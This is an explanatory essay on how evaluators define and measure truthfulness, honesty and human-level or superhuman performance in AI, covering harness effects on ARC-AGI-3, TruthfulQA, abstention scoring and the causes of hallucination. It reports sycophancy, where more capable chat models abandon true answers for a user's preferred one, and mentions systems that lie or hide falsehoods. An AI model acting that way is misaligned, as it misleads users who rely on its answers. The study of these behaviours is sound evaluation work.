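# Defining truthfulness, honesty, human-level and superhuman performance for AI evaluation

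## What a definition must specify before a claim can be tested

Developers and independent testers evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems and then describe them as truthful, honest, human-level or superhuman. All four terms come from ordinary speech, where people use them without stating a standard, but an evaluation needs one. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same system and reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake, if one counts a refusal as a failure and the other does not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge.

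### The parts of an evaluation

Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text, and so can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Evaluators usually test them with a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems in which an answer counts as right when it exactly matches the stored one. The stored answers are the ground truth, meaning whatever the evaluation treats as correct. If a stored answer is wrong, the right answer is marked wrong. When people take the same test, they form the reference group, and their score is the human baseline.

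A model is tested through software, called the harness, that gives it prompts, tools, memory and sometimes repeated attempts. The choice of harness can change the score a lot. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3% when the model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and the software summarised old history instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the experiment shows that "the model's score" was a score for a model plus some settings. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, tools included, though they concede that a model then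 seems to gain intelligence from its harness.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do, so evaluators have to test them differently. To measure a capability, they look for the system's best performance, and may rewrite the prompts until it stops refusing or misreading the task. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for third-party testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this capability elicitation. The same procedure can ruin a test of propensity, because rewriting the prompts can change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

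Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a curve from psychological testing on which more is always better:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's level, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with θ. A system whose level equals the difficulty succeeds half the time; with a = 1, a system two units above it succeeds about 88% of the time. The formula for propensities multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)), and rescales the product to peak at 1, so success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. One of the paper's examples is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%.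 The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best, and a system can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

Claims of superhuman performance are usually about capability, but truthfulness and honesty depend largely on propensity. A model that can give the right dose of a drug, but gives a wrong one because the user seems to want it, has the capability to be truthful but lacks the propensity. One of the four propensities in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' experiments is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of making claims about things one does not know. Too much of it produces falsehoods, while too little produces a system that hardly answers anything, which would score very well on a test that counts only false statements.

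### Concept, operational definition and measure

Social scientists have long had to measure things like democracy or ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI evaluation is the same kind of measurement task. They borrow a scheme that distinguishes a broad concept, the explicit definition that narrows it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements.

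Honesty is a broad concept that can include not lying, keeping promises, and volunteering inconvenient facts. An operational definition picks out something a tester can check. For example, it might count a statement as honest if it matches the system's belief, defined as the answer the system gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward a different one. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, roughly follows this approach. The measure turns the definition into a number, such as the share of prompts on which the system doesn't lie. Either step can go wrong independently of the other. A definition may capture the wrong part of the concept, which is a matter of dispute for anyone who cares about honesty, or a careless grader may misapply a good definition, which is a technical fault.

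Even careful definitions of the same concept can classify the same answer differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as honest if it is the value that the system's beliefs make most probable. Suppose a system gives one city a 40% probability of being the right answer and no other city more than 20%. Naming the first city is honest under this definition, but dishonest under one that requires the speaker to think a statement more likely true than false.

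A test has construct validity, a concept from 1950s psychological testing, if it measures the quality it is named after. Evaluators can gather evidence of this by checking whether scores agree with other tests of the same quality, do not track unrelated things, and predict behaviour elsewhere. Mathematics benchmarks have sometimes failed the second check. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores rise and fall with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

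### The claim template

A testable claim names seven things. The table lists them, with some of the readings that each leaves open for two typical headlines.

| What the claim names | "Model X is truthful" | "Model X is superhuman at Y" |
|---|---|---|
| System and harness | the model alone, or with web search | one plain attempt, or an agent with tools and memory |
| Tasks and how evaluators sampled them | a random draw of users' questions, or questions that invite a common error | the whole of Y, or the part that a program can score |
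| Standard of comparison | an answer key, or the verdict of experts | the median adult, the median professional, or the best person alive |
| Conditions | neutral questions, or users who press for a false answer | equal time and tools for both sides, or unequal |
| Measure | share of questions with a true answer, or share without a false one | accuracy, speed, cost or number of moves |
| How scores combine | average over all questions, or the worst subject | average score, or a win on every task |
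| Margin and uncertainty | a fixed threshold, or fewer falsehoods than an older model | any lead, or a lead larger than the sampling error |

With only two readings per row, each headline already covers 2^7 = 128 different claims.

In a hypothetical test of truthfulness, an evaluator asks Model X 1,000 questions. Ordinary users wrote 800 of them, and the other 200 invite a popular misconception, like the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. The model must score at least 90% to be called "truthful".

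| | True | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary questions | 760 | 16 | 24 |
| 200 misleading questions | 90 | 80 | 30 |

Model X avoids a false statement on 904 of all 1,000 questions, or 90.4%, and passes. If the two sets count equally, its score is the average of 98% and 60%, which is 79%, and it fails. If only true answers earn credit, its pooled score is 85%, and it also fails. A measure of honesty compares the model's statements with its beliefs instead of with the truth. If 80 of the 96 false statements match what Model X answers without pressure, the other 16 are lies, and it believes all of its true answers, then it tells no lie on 984 of 1,000 prompts. A developer could therefore report 98.4% honesty while a critic, using the same transcript, reports a 40% rate of falsehood on misleading questions.

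*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, provides a real example of "superhuman at Y". The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level of each game was the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels. In the template's terms, the system is Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, inside a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. The measure is the number of actions. The reference group excludes everyone who failed the level, so it is stronger than the public at large.

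Astra's score also depends on the harness. Its best score on the benchmark's semi-private games was 62.7% with the plainer harness that ARC Prize uses for all developers' models, and 99.9% with the harness that preserves reasoning. OpenAI had earlier estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so even the lower figure might count as better than the average tester, if the two sets of games are equally hard. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two numbers came from different harnesses, though TNW had itself printed the comparison without that caveat. Both harnesses are reasonable choices, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the plainer one to treat all developers alike, and OpenAI uses the richer one because its products run that way.

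The last row of the table is easy to neglect. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose Model X answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, or 85%, and the human baseline is 82%, which we treat as exact for simplicity. If Model X gives the same answers on every run, it beats the baseline on those 200 questions. But if we treat the 200 questions as a sample of similar questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 80% to 90% and includes the human score, so the result doesn't establish that Model X is better than the reference group at questions of this kind.

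A claim that passes on all seven counts still applies only to the tested conditions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the further steps that people tend to take all at once: from the test to a general capability, then to new tasks and another site, and then to consequences under human review. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

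A review by Bean and colleagues offers evidence on how often benchmarks state such things. It started from 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and coded the final 445.

Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. So nearly three in five benchmarks had either a contested definition (about 37%) or none (about 22%). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Comparisons with a human baseline appeared in 32.4%, so for about two thirds of these benchmarks,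 testing a claim of human-level performance would require human data that the original article does not supply.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. That goes further than the review does. An article that does not argue for its test's validity may still describe a good test, and Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They object to treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The review's percentages are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Most articles had one primary reviewer, and on the 46 articles that two reviewers coded, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review omits benchmarks that companies release outside the conferences.

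In July 2026, the International Network's government members issued guidance that repeats, in nearly the same words, the review's advice that testers should give a precise operational definition, state its scope and measure sub-components separately. But the guidance does not cover propensity evaluations, which most claims of truthfulness and honesty depend on.

### The case against fixed definitions

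One objection to the template is that everyday concepts are richer than any measure. A system that never contradicts its own beliefs can still mislead by leaving things out, and most people would not call it honest. This objection draws on an older philosophical worry, the fallacy of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing with a quantity. A second objection is that a fixed measure becomes a target. When many developers work to raise one score, they keep the techniques that suit that test, and the score gradually becomes a worse measure of the quality it stood for. The International Network adds that automatic grading favours whatever a machine can score easily.

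The first complaint is right that the concept is rich, but leaving the word undefined does not preserve that richness, because somebody still has to mark the answers. Wallach and colleagues describe two benchmarks of stereotyping that gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide alone whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group was a stereotype. The benchmarks therefore had several operational definitions, none of which readers could inspect. On reification, Burden (2024) replies in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that science has many useful constructs that nobody observes directly, such as gravity, and that they are justified by a shared meaning and successful prediction. A measure of honesty should be dropped if it predicts nothing about behaviour outside the test, but it can be kept if it predicts a good deal and its results are described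 no more broadly than its definition allows.

The second complaint is harder to answer, because publishing a measure does invite people to aim at it. Testers can keep some questions secret, replace old ones and use several measures at once, but these steps don't remove the pressure altogether. A definition does let testers check whether scores still reflect the ability being measured. Researchers wrote new problems of the GSM8K type and found that models scored significantly lower on them, a likely sign that the originals had leaked into training data. They could run this check only because the GSM8K paper had described clearly enough what kind of problem the benchmark contained.

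## Truthfulness: avoiding false statements

An AI system is truthful to the degree that it avoids making false statements, whatever it believes and whatever its reasons for speaking. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, developed this definition as a basis for possible standards and laws on what AI systems may say. A perfectly truthful system would satisfy the following rule for every statement S:

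states(S) ⇒ S is true.

No system that says very much will avoid false statements completely, so in practice a system counts as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. A system that says nothing would meet this standard perfectly, a consequence Evans accepts in a related call for research proposals. A truthful system may give vague answers, refuse to answer, or withhold information. It will be more useful if it is also knowledgeable and candid, but those qualities need separate scores.

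Evans and colleagues call avoiding false statements narrow truthfulness. Broad truthfulness also includes not using true statements to mislead, and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. Suppose a chatbot selling a house says the roof is new but doesn't mention that the cellar has flooded. If the roof is new, the chatbot is narrowly truthful, but few buyers would call it broadly truthful. Evans and colleagues want systems to be broadly truthful, but think broad truthfulness is too vague to enforce.

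### Negligent falsehoods

Even the narrow rule is hard to enforce, because people often don't know which statements are false. Evans and colleagues therefore target "suspected falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The threshold depends on the subject and on how confidently the system speaks. A claim with a 60% chance of being true might fail if stated flatly but pass if qualified with "probably".

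A falsehood is negligent only if an AI system could feasibly have recognised that the statement was unacceptably likely to be false, given the information available to it and the abilities of AI at the time. The particular system's motive and weaknesses are irrelevant. If its weaknesses counted as an excuse, a company could escape blame by deploying a bad system.

*Truthful AI* offers two ways to judge whether a false statement is negligent. One is to compare it with what similar AI systems would say in the same situation. Suppose a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, but the hat blocks only one band. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have said something more accurate or "I don't know". This test fails when all the systems in a market have the same incentive to exaggerate. The other way is to have evaluators and a reference group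 of AI systems each score the statement's accuracy between 0 and 1. The statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The evaluators have tested the hat and score the claim at 0.1. The reference systems have read the manufacturer's data sheet and score it at 0.2, so the claim is negligent. If the data sheet was wrong, the reference systems might score the claim at 0.9, and then it is false but not negligent. The seller may still be to blame if it should have given its system better information.

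Evaluating truthfulness doesn't require finding out what a system believes, and Evans and colleagues give several reasons for preferring such a standard. There is no agreed method for attributing beliefs to a language model, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one that outsiders cannot interpret. A product made of many interacting AI systems may also state a falsehood that no single part of it disbelieves, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who has been kept in the dark. They also worry that training for honesty could distort a system's beliefs. If developers reward a system both for making a useful false claim and for saying only what it believes, it can earn both rewards by coming to believe the claim, and it would then keep making the false claim sincerely.

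These are good reasons not to rely on honesty alone, though the preferred standard has a large drawback of its own. Evaluators no longer need to inspect the system's internals, but they need to know the facts at least as well as the system does, and on some questions nobody will. Evans and colleagues would keep honesty tests as a supplement, since a system that contradicts its own beliefs is worrying even when the particular statement isn't negligent.

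### What the measure has to fix

A percentage of falsehoods means little until the tester says what the percentage is of. Two natural choices are

rate per claim = false claims / all claims

rate per answer = answers with at least one false claim / all answers.

In a made-up comparison, Model A gives short answers and Model B gives long ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
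| Claims | 200 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 12 | 40 |
| Answers with a false claim | 12 | 30 |
| Rate per claim | 6% | 4% |
| Rate per answer | 12% | 30% |

A smaller share of Model B's claims are false, but its answers are much more likely to contain a falsehood. If each claim is false with probability p, independently of the others, then a text of n claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a conversation of five answers, this probability is 46% for Model A (ten claims) and 87% for Model B (fifty claims). Someone who will act on a whole answer, such as a patient reading about a drug, should care about the rate per answer. The rate per claim suits an editor who checks each sentence anyway. As Evans and colleagues point out, the rate per claim is also easy to manipulate by adding obvious truths. If Model A added eight trivial facts to every answer, its rate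 per claim would drop from 6% to 1.2%, even though it made just as many false claims.

Errors also differ in severity. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a larger a puts more emphasis on severe falsehoods. Suppose one system makes ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.5, and another makes two outright falsehoods, each with an accuracy of 0. With a = 1, the totals are 5 and 2, so the first system scores worse. With a = 3, they are 1.25 and 2, so the second scores worse. The concept of truthfulness doesn't determine the value of a. Evans and colleagues think severe falsehoods do a significant share of the harm, which favors a high value, but a medical regulator and a newspaper could reasonably choose different values.

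Measuring a system's average truthfulness on ordinary questions takes a large sample when falsehoods are rare. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, a test of 3,000 inputs will catch about three. The sample also has to resemble real use, or a system might be truthful with testers but not with customers. Evans uses "robust truthfulness" to mean staying truthful on any well-formed input a person might produce, including deliberate attempts to make the system say something false. He thinks it would be too strict to demand that such a system never say anything false, since it might blamelessly misunderstand a newly coined word. It could instead be required to correct its errors quickly once someone points them out. *Truthful AI* proposes a similar worst-case standard, that a system should never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. Testers could check this with automatic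 follow-up questions.

The last choice is the standard of truth, which may be the facts, the consensus of experts, or a document that the user supplied. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of popular misconceptions, uses the literal truth about the real world, so it counts "Libras have friendly personalities" as false even though an astrologer would accept it.

### Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination

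Researchers call agreement with the facts "factuality" and agreement with a source document "faithfulness". A statement can have one without the other when the source is wrong. If a company's report says that profits rose by 5% when they actually fell, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful but false, and one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful. Suppose that, of 100 statements in a set of summaries, 82 are both true and supported by the source, 10 are supported but false, 5 are true but absent from the source, and 3 are neither true nor supported. The summaries are 92% faithful and 87% factual, and a developer could report either number as "truthfulness".

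"Hallucination" covers failures of both kinds. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), an article on the regulation of generative AI, lists seven categories of hallucination. In a factuality hallucination, the model invents facts or contradicts established ones, for example by saying that Edison invented the telephone. In a consistency hallucination, the output conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied text, or the model's own reasoning. In a reference hallucination, the model cites a source that doesn't exist or attributes a claim to the wrong source. The other categories include flattery and oversimplification, and some of these need not contain a false statement. Under this usage, a low rate of hallucination is a broader standard than truthfulness and is harder to measure.

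Evans uses "hallucination" far more narrowly, for falsehoods that arise because a model has learned its training text badly. For example, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643, and no large body of human writing contains that mistake. When the same model says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it is repeating a superstition that it learned accurately from its training text. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood. Li and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, like any other factual error. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether hallucinations are becoming rarer simply because one of them leaves out superstitions.

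Li and colleagues also warn against equating truth with accuracy, which often means only agreement with the stored answers. "Truthfulness" can also be used to refer to what a model believes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal states of language models. They called these classifiers truthfulness probes because an ideal one would tell whether the model believes a text to be true. Under the definitions in *Truthful AI*, such a probe tests belief, which is relevant to honesty. However, the training labels recorded whether each statement was factually true, so the probes could reveal a difference between truth and belief only on statements that the model gets wrong.

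### Hard cases

Fiction is the clearest case of sentences that are false, or look false, without being obvious failures of truthfulness. A novelist who writes that a dragon landed in Paris makes no claim about the real Paris, and neither does a system that writes the sentence at a user's request. Problems arise when nothing marks a statement as fiction. One question in TruthfulQA asks for a reasonable defence against someone you suspect of being a vampire in real life. GPT-3 recommended inviting them in and staking them, which would be acceptable in a film but counts as false under the literal standard. A person who took the same test answered a question about ugly ducklings by saying that "in the fictional Hans Christian Andersen tale" the duckling becomes a swan. This answer is true because it describes the story rather than real birds. An automatic grader, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and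 colleagues trained to imitate human judgements, still marked it false.

To judge whether a metaphor is true, an evaluator must first decide what the speaker claimed. Evans and colleagues have a rule for ambiguous sentences that also works well here. It averages the accuracy of a sentence's possible readings, weighting each by how likely a listener is to take the sentence that way. Their example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. If nine listeners in ten think of height, the accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Almost nobody takes "the company is drowning in debt" literally, so the literal reading gets a weight near zero and the sentence's accuracy depends on the company's finances. The rule makes truth depend on the audience, so a sentence that is harmless among adults could be a falsehood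 in a product for small children.

Vague predicates have no hidden exact meaning, so if a system says that a parcel will arrive "around 2pm" and it comes at 2:25, a score between 0 and 1 describes the result better than a verdict of true or false. Converting such scores into verdicts loses information. TruthfulQA's graders gave 0.9 to the statement that a smashed mirror will "shatter into a million pieces", and treated any score of 0.5 or more as true. A model that exaggerated this much in every answer would be 100% truthful by the verdicts but 90% by the average score.

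On disputed questions, *Truthful AI* proposes penalising overconfidence rather than the position itself. Stating flatly that "a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would be negligent, but the claim would pass if it mentioned the conflicting evidence. A system could also say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues accept this because dissent is how people discover that a consensus is mistaken. They worry that systems will use too many caveats, and hope that irritated users will push developers to prevent this. They also concede that a very skilled deceiver could mislead people with properly hedged claims. The standard therefore gives the least protection where evaluators are least able to settle the facts.

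The standards differ most clearly when an expert consensus is later overturned. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid until research in the 1980s pointed to a bacterium. If an AI system had repeated the medical textbooks in 1975, its statement would have been false according to the facts, true according to expert opinion, and a blameless error under the negligence standard, since nothing available at the time would have exposed it. Evans would probably still call that system truthful. A second system that flatly asserted the bacterial theory in 1975 would have been right, yet evaluators would have marked its claim as a suspected falsehood. *Truthful AI* recommends that evaluators keep such verdicts provisional and reverse the penalty when the evidence changes, but a reversal would do little for a developer who had already withdrawn the product.

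Finally, a user may ask for a false sentence. Evans calls these "obedient" falsehoods. In one example, a prompt presents "Berlin are the capital of France" as both false and ungrammatical, then asks for a grammatical version with the same meaning. A system that complies writes a false sentence, but the prompt already labels it as false and nobody is misled, so it seems reasonable not to count it. A fake customer review is different because its readers never see the request. Evans and colleagues would hold either the developer or the person giving the instructions responsible, depending on who caused the falsehood. A tester therefore has to record who the audience is as well as what the system wrote.

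### TruthfulQA and what became of it

TruthfulQA was an early attempt to measure truthfulness by this definition. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 and added 380 that they had not tested on the model. They graded the answers themselves, without seeing which model had produced them. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting a falsehood, so "No comment" passed. They scored informativeness separately, by whether the answer reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

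The table gives some of the results. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For the models, the last column is the share of answers that were informative, which Lin and colleagues report separately, minus the share that were both true and informative.

| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
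| GPT-3, 175 billion, standard prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, 350 million, standard prompt | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 44.0% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million | 58.0% | 8.0% | 41.2% |

The "helpful" prompt told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It raised the share of true answers by almost 38 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both true and informative by only 3. Most of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model, did just as well on truth, at 58%, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative. The 58% also overstates its truthfulness. Its average truth score was only 0.41, so many of the answers counted as true must have been borderline. These were probably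 replies like a bare "No" to a "why" question, which have no truth value and score exactly 0.5.

Larger models did worse, a finding that attracted attention. GPT-3's score dropped from 37.0% to 20.4% as model size increased, and the score of GPT-Neo/J, an openly released family of similar models, dropped from 43.6% to 26.8%. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models imitating human writing more closely, including its misconceptions. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

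The way the questions were selected can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 answered them incorrectly, but GPT-Neo/J played no part in the selection and showed the same decline, as did GPT-3 on the 380 unfiltered questions. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they normally do. The evidence for imitation is fairly strong, but whether larger models do worse depends on the measure. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size in both families, though the larger models also gave many more false answers.

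The human score is less reliable than its prominence suggests. It came from one participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access. Lin and colleagues suspected that about a third of the answers they marked false reflected disagreement with their grading, and estimated that people who read the instructions would dispute 2–6% of their evaluations. This uncertainty hardly affects a comparison of 94% with 58%, but a score of 96% would not show that a model was more truthful than people.

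The downward trend did not last in newer models. Lin and colleagues later added results for several of these, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily. Among the largest of the newer models, scores on the multiple-choice version rose very slowly with size. A straight-line extrapolation predicted a score of only 48% for an InstructGPT model with 10^20 parameters, but Lin and colleagues rightly doubted that progress would be that slow.

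By 2024 the relationship had clearly reversed, with more capable models scoring higher on TruthfulQA. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Across 26 chat models, the rank correlation between general capability and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was 81.2%, about the same as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The correlation with the amount of computation used in training was 83.1%. Models without any chat training also showed the pattern, at 69.7%, so training in politeness and caution can't explain all of it.

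Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present general gains in capability as progress on safety, and they consider TruthfulQA highly prone to it. A laboratory could train a bigger model, get a higher score, and announce that it had made its system more truthful. The announcement might be correct in the narrow sense, because a system with more knowledge can avoid more falsehoods, but the score is not evidence that the laboratory did anything about truthfulness beyond making the model more capable. The finding is limited by the wide range of model sizes, from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Such a range tends to produce high correlations, so the score might still distinguish between models of similar strength. Another limit is the multiple-choice format, which gives a model no way to decline to answer and so removes the feature that separated truthfulness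 from accuracy in the original definition.

The same study measured sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. Ren and colleagues scored it so that higher meant less sycophantic, and found a correlation with capability of −66.8%. The more capable chat models were more likely to abandon a true answer for the one a user preferred, even though they were better at picking the true answer to a neutral question.

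## Declining to answer and stating confidence

A system that always says "no comment" is perfectly truthful but useless, so TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately. Many other tests sort responses into correct, wrong and abstained, then combine the three counts into one number. Abstaining means declining to answer or answering without committing to a claim. There are several reasonable ways to combine the counts, and they can rank the same systems differently.

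### Four scores for the same answers

Let c, w and a be the shares of questions that a system answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains on, so that c + w + a = 1. Four common measures are

accuracy = c

share not false = c + a

accuracy when attempted = c / (c + w)

penalised score = c − p·w, where p is the number of points that an error costs.

Suppose system A answers all of 100 questions, while system B abstains on 40 of them.

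| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Share not false | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 60% | 83% |
| Points with p = 0.1 | 56 | 49 |
| Points with p = 1 | 20 | 40 |

A has higher accuracy, but B scores higher on the two measures that leave out abstentions or don't count them as failures. With a penalty of p points per error, A scores 60 − 40p and B scores 50 − 10p. These scores are equal when p = 1/3, so A is ahead if the penalty is less than a third of a point and B is ahead if it is more.

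Each of the four measures can mislead when used alone. The silent system scores 100% on the share of answers that aren't false, and a system that answers one easy question and then stops has 100% accuracy when attempted. Under the penalised score, the silent system gets zero points, so with a high enough penalty it outscores any system that makes mistakes. B's score drops below zero when the penalty for an error exceeds 5 points, and A's does when it exceeds 1.5.

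### When an answer is worth giving

The choice of p amounts to a choice of how confident a system should be before it answers. If a system's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q − p(1 − q) points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

q > p / (1 + p).

Solving t = p/(1 + p) for p gives p = t/(1 − t), the penalty that sets the threshold at a chosen confidence t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes printing this rule in a test's instructions to tell the system the penalty for an error. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

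A penalty of 1/3 corresponds to t = 0.25, so the ranking of A and B reverses at a threshold of 25%. A gives 40 more answers than B, with 10 more correct and 30 more wrong. The extra answers are right a quarter of the time, so they are useful only to someone who would accept an answer with a 25% chance of being right. That might be reasonable for a pub quiz, or for a programmer who can test each suggestion in seconds, but not for a nurse looking up a dose.

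OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives a more lopsided, real example. It uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but it scores lower overall once the penalty for an error exceeds 2/49 of a point. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, and hardly anyone wants answers that are wrong 24 times out of 25. With a penalty of 1, however, both models score below zero, which is what a system that always abstains would score.

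### Does right-or-wrong grading cause hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, use this arithmetic to explain why language models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They first claim that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, will produce a model that makes errors even if the text contained none.

The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If this classifier often gets it wrong, the model must also generate many errors:

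error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid responses / erroneous responses) − δ.

Here δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often the training text contains them. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier misjudges 15% of cases and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate must be at least 0.30 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 28%. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

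*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 theory behind this result has no real notion of truth. A "fact" there is anything that the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version does better because it starts with separate sets of valid and erroneous statements and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text is full of superstition and error, but that should raise the model's error rate. The result seems sound for models fresh from pretraining, though most people use models that have had much more training.

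Further training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a database of answers joined to a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer. This refutes the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable, although such a system has a much easier job than a language model, which must recognise which of its own answers are doubtful. OpenAI argues in its post that recognising doubt can be easier than answering correctly, since a small model that has learned no Māori can say so.

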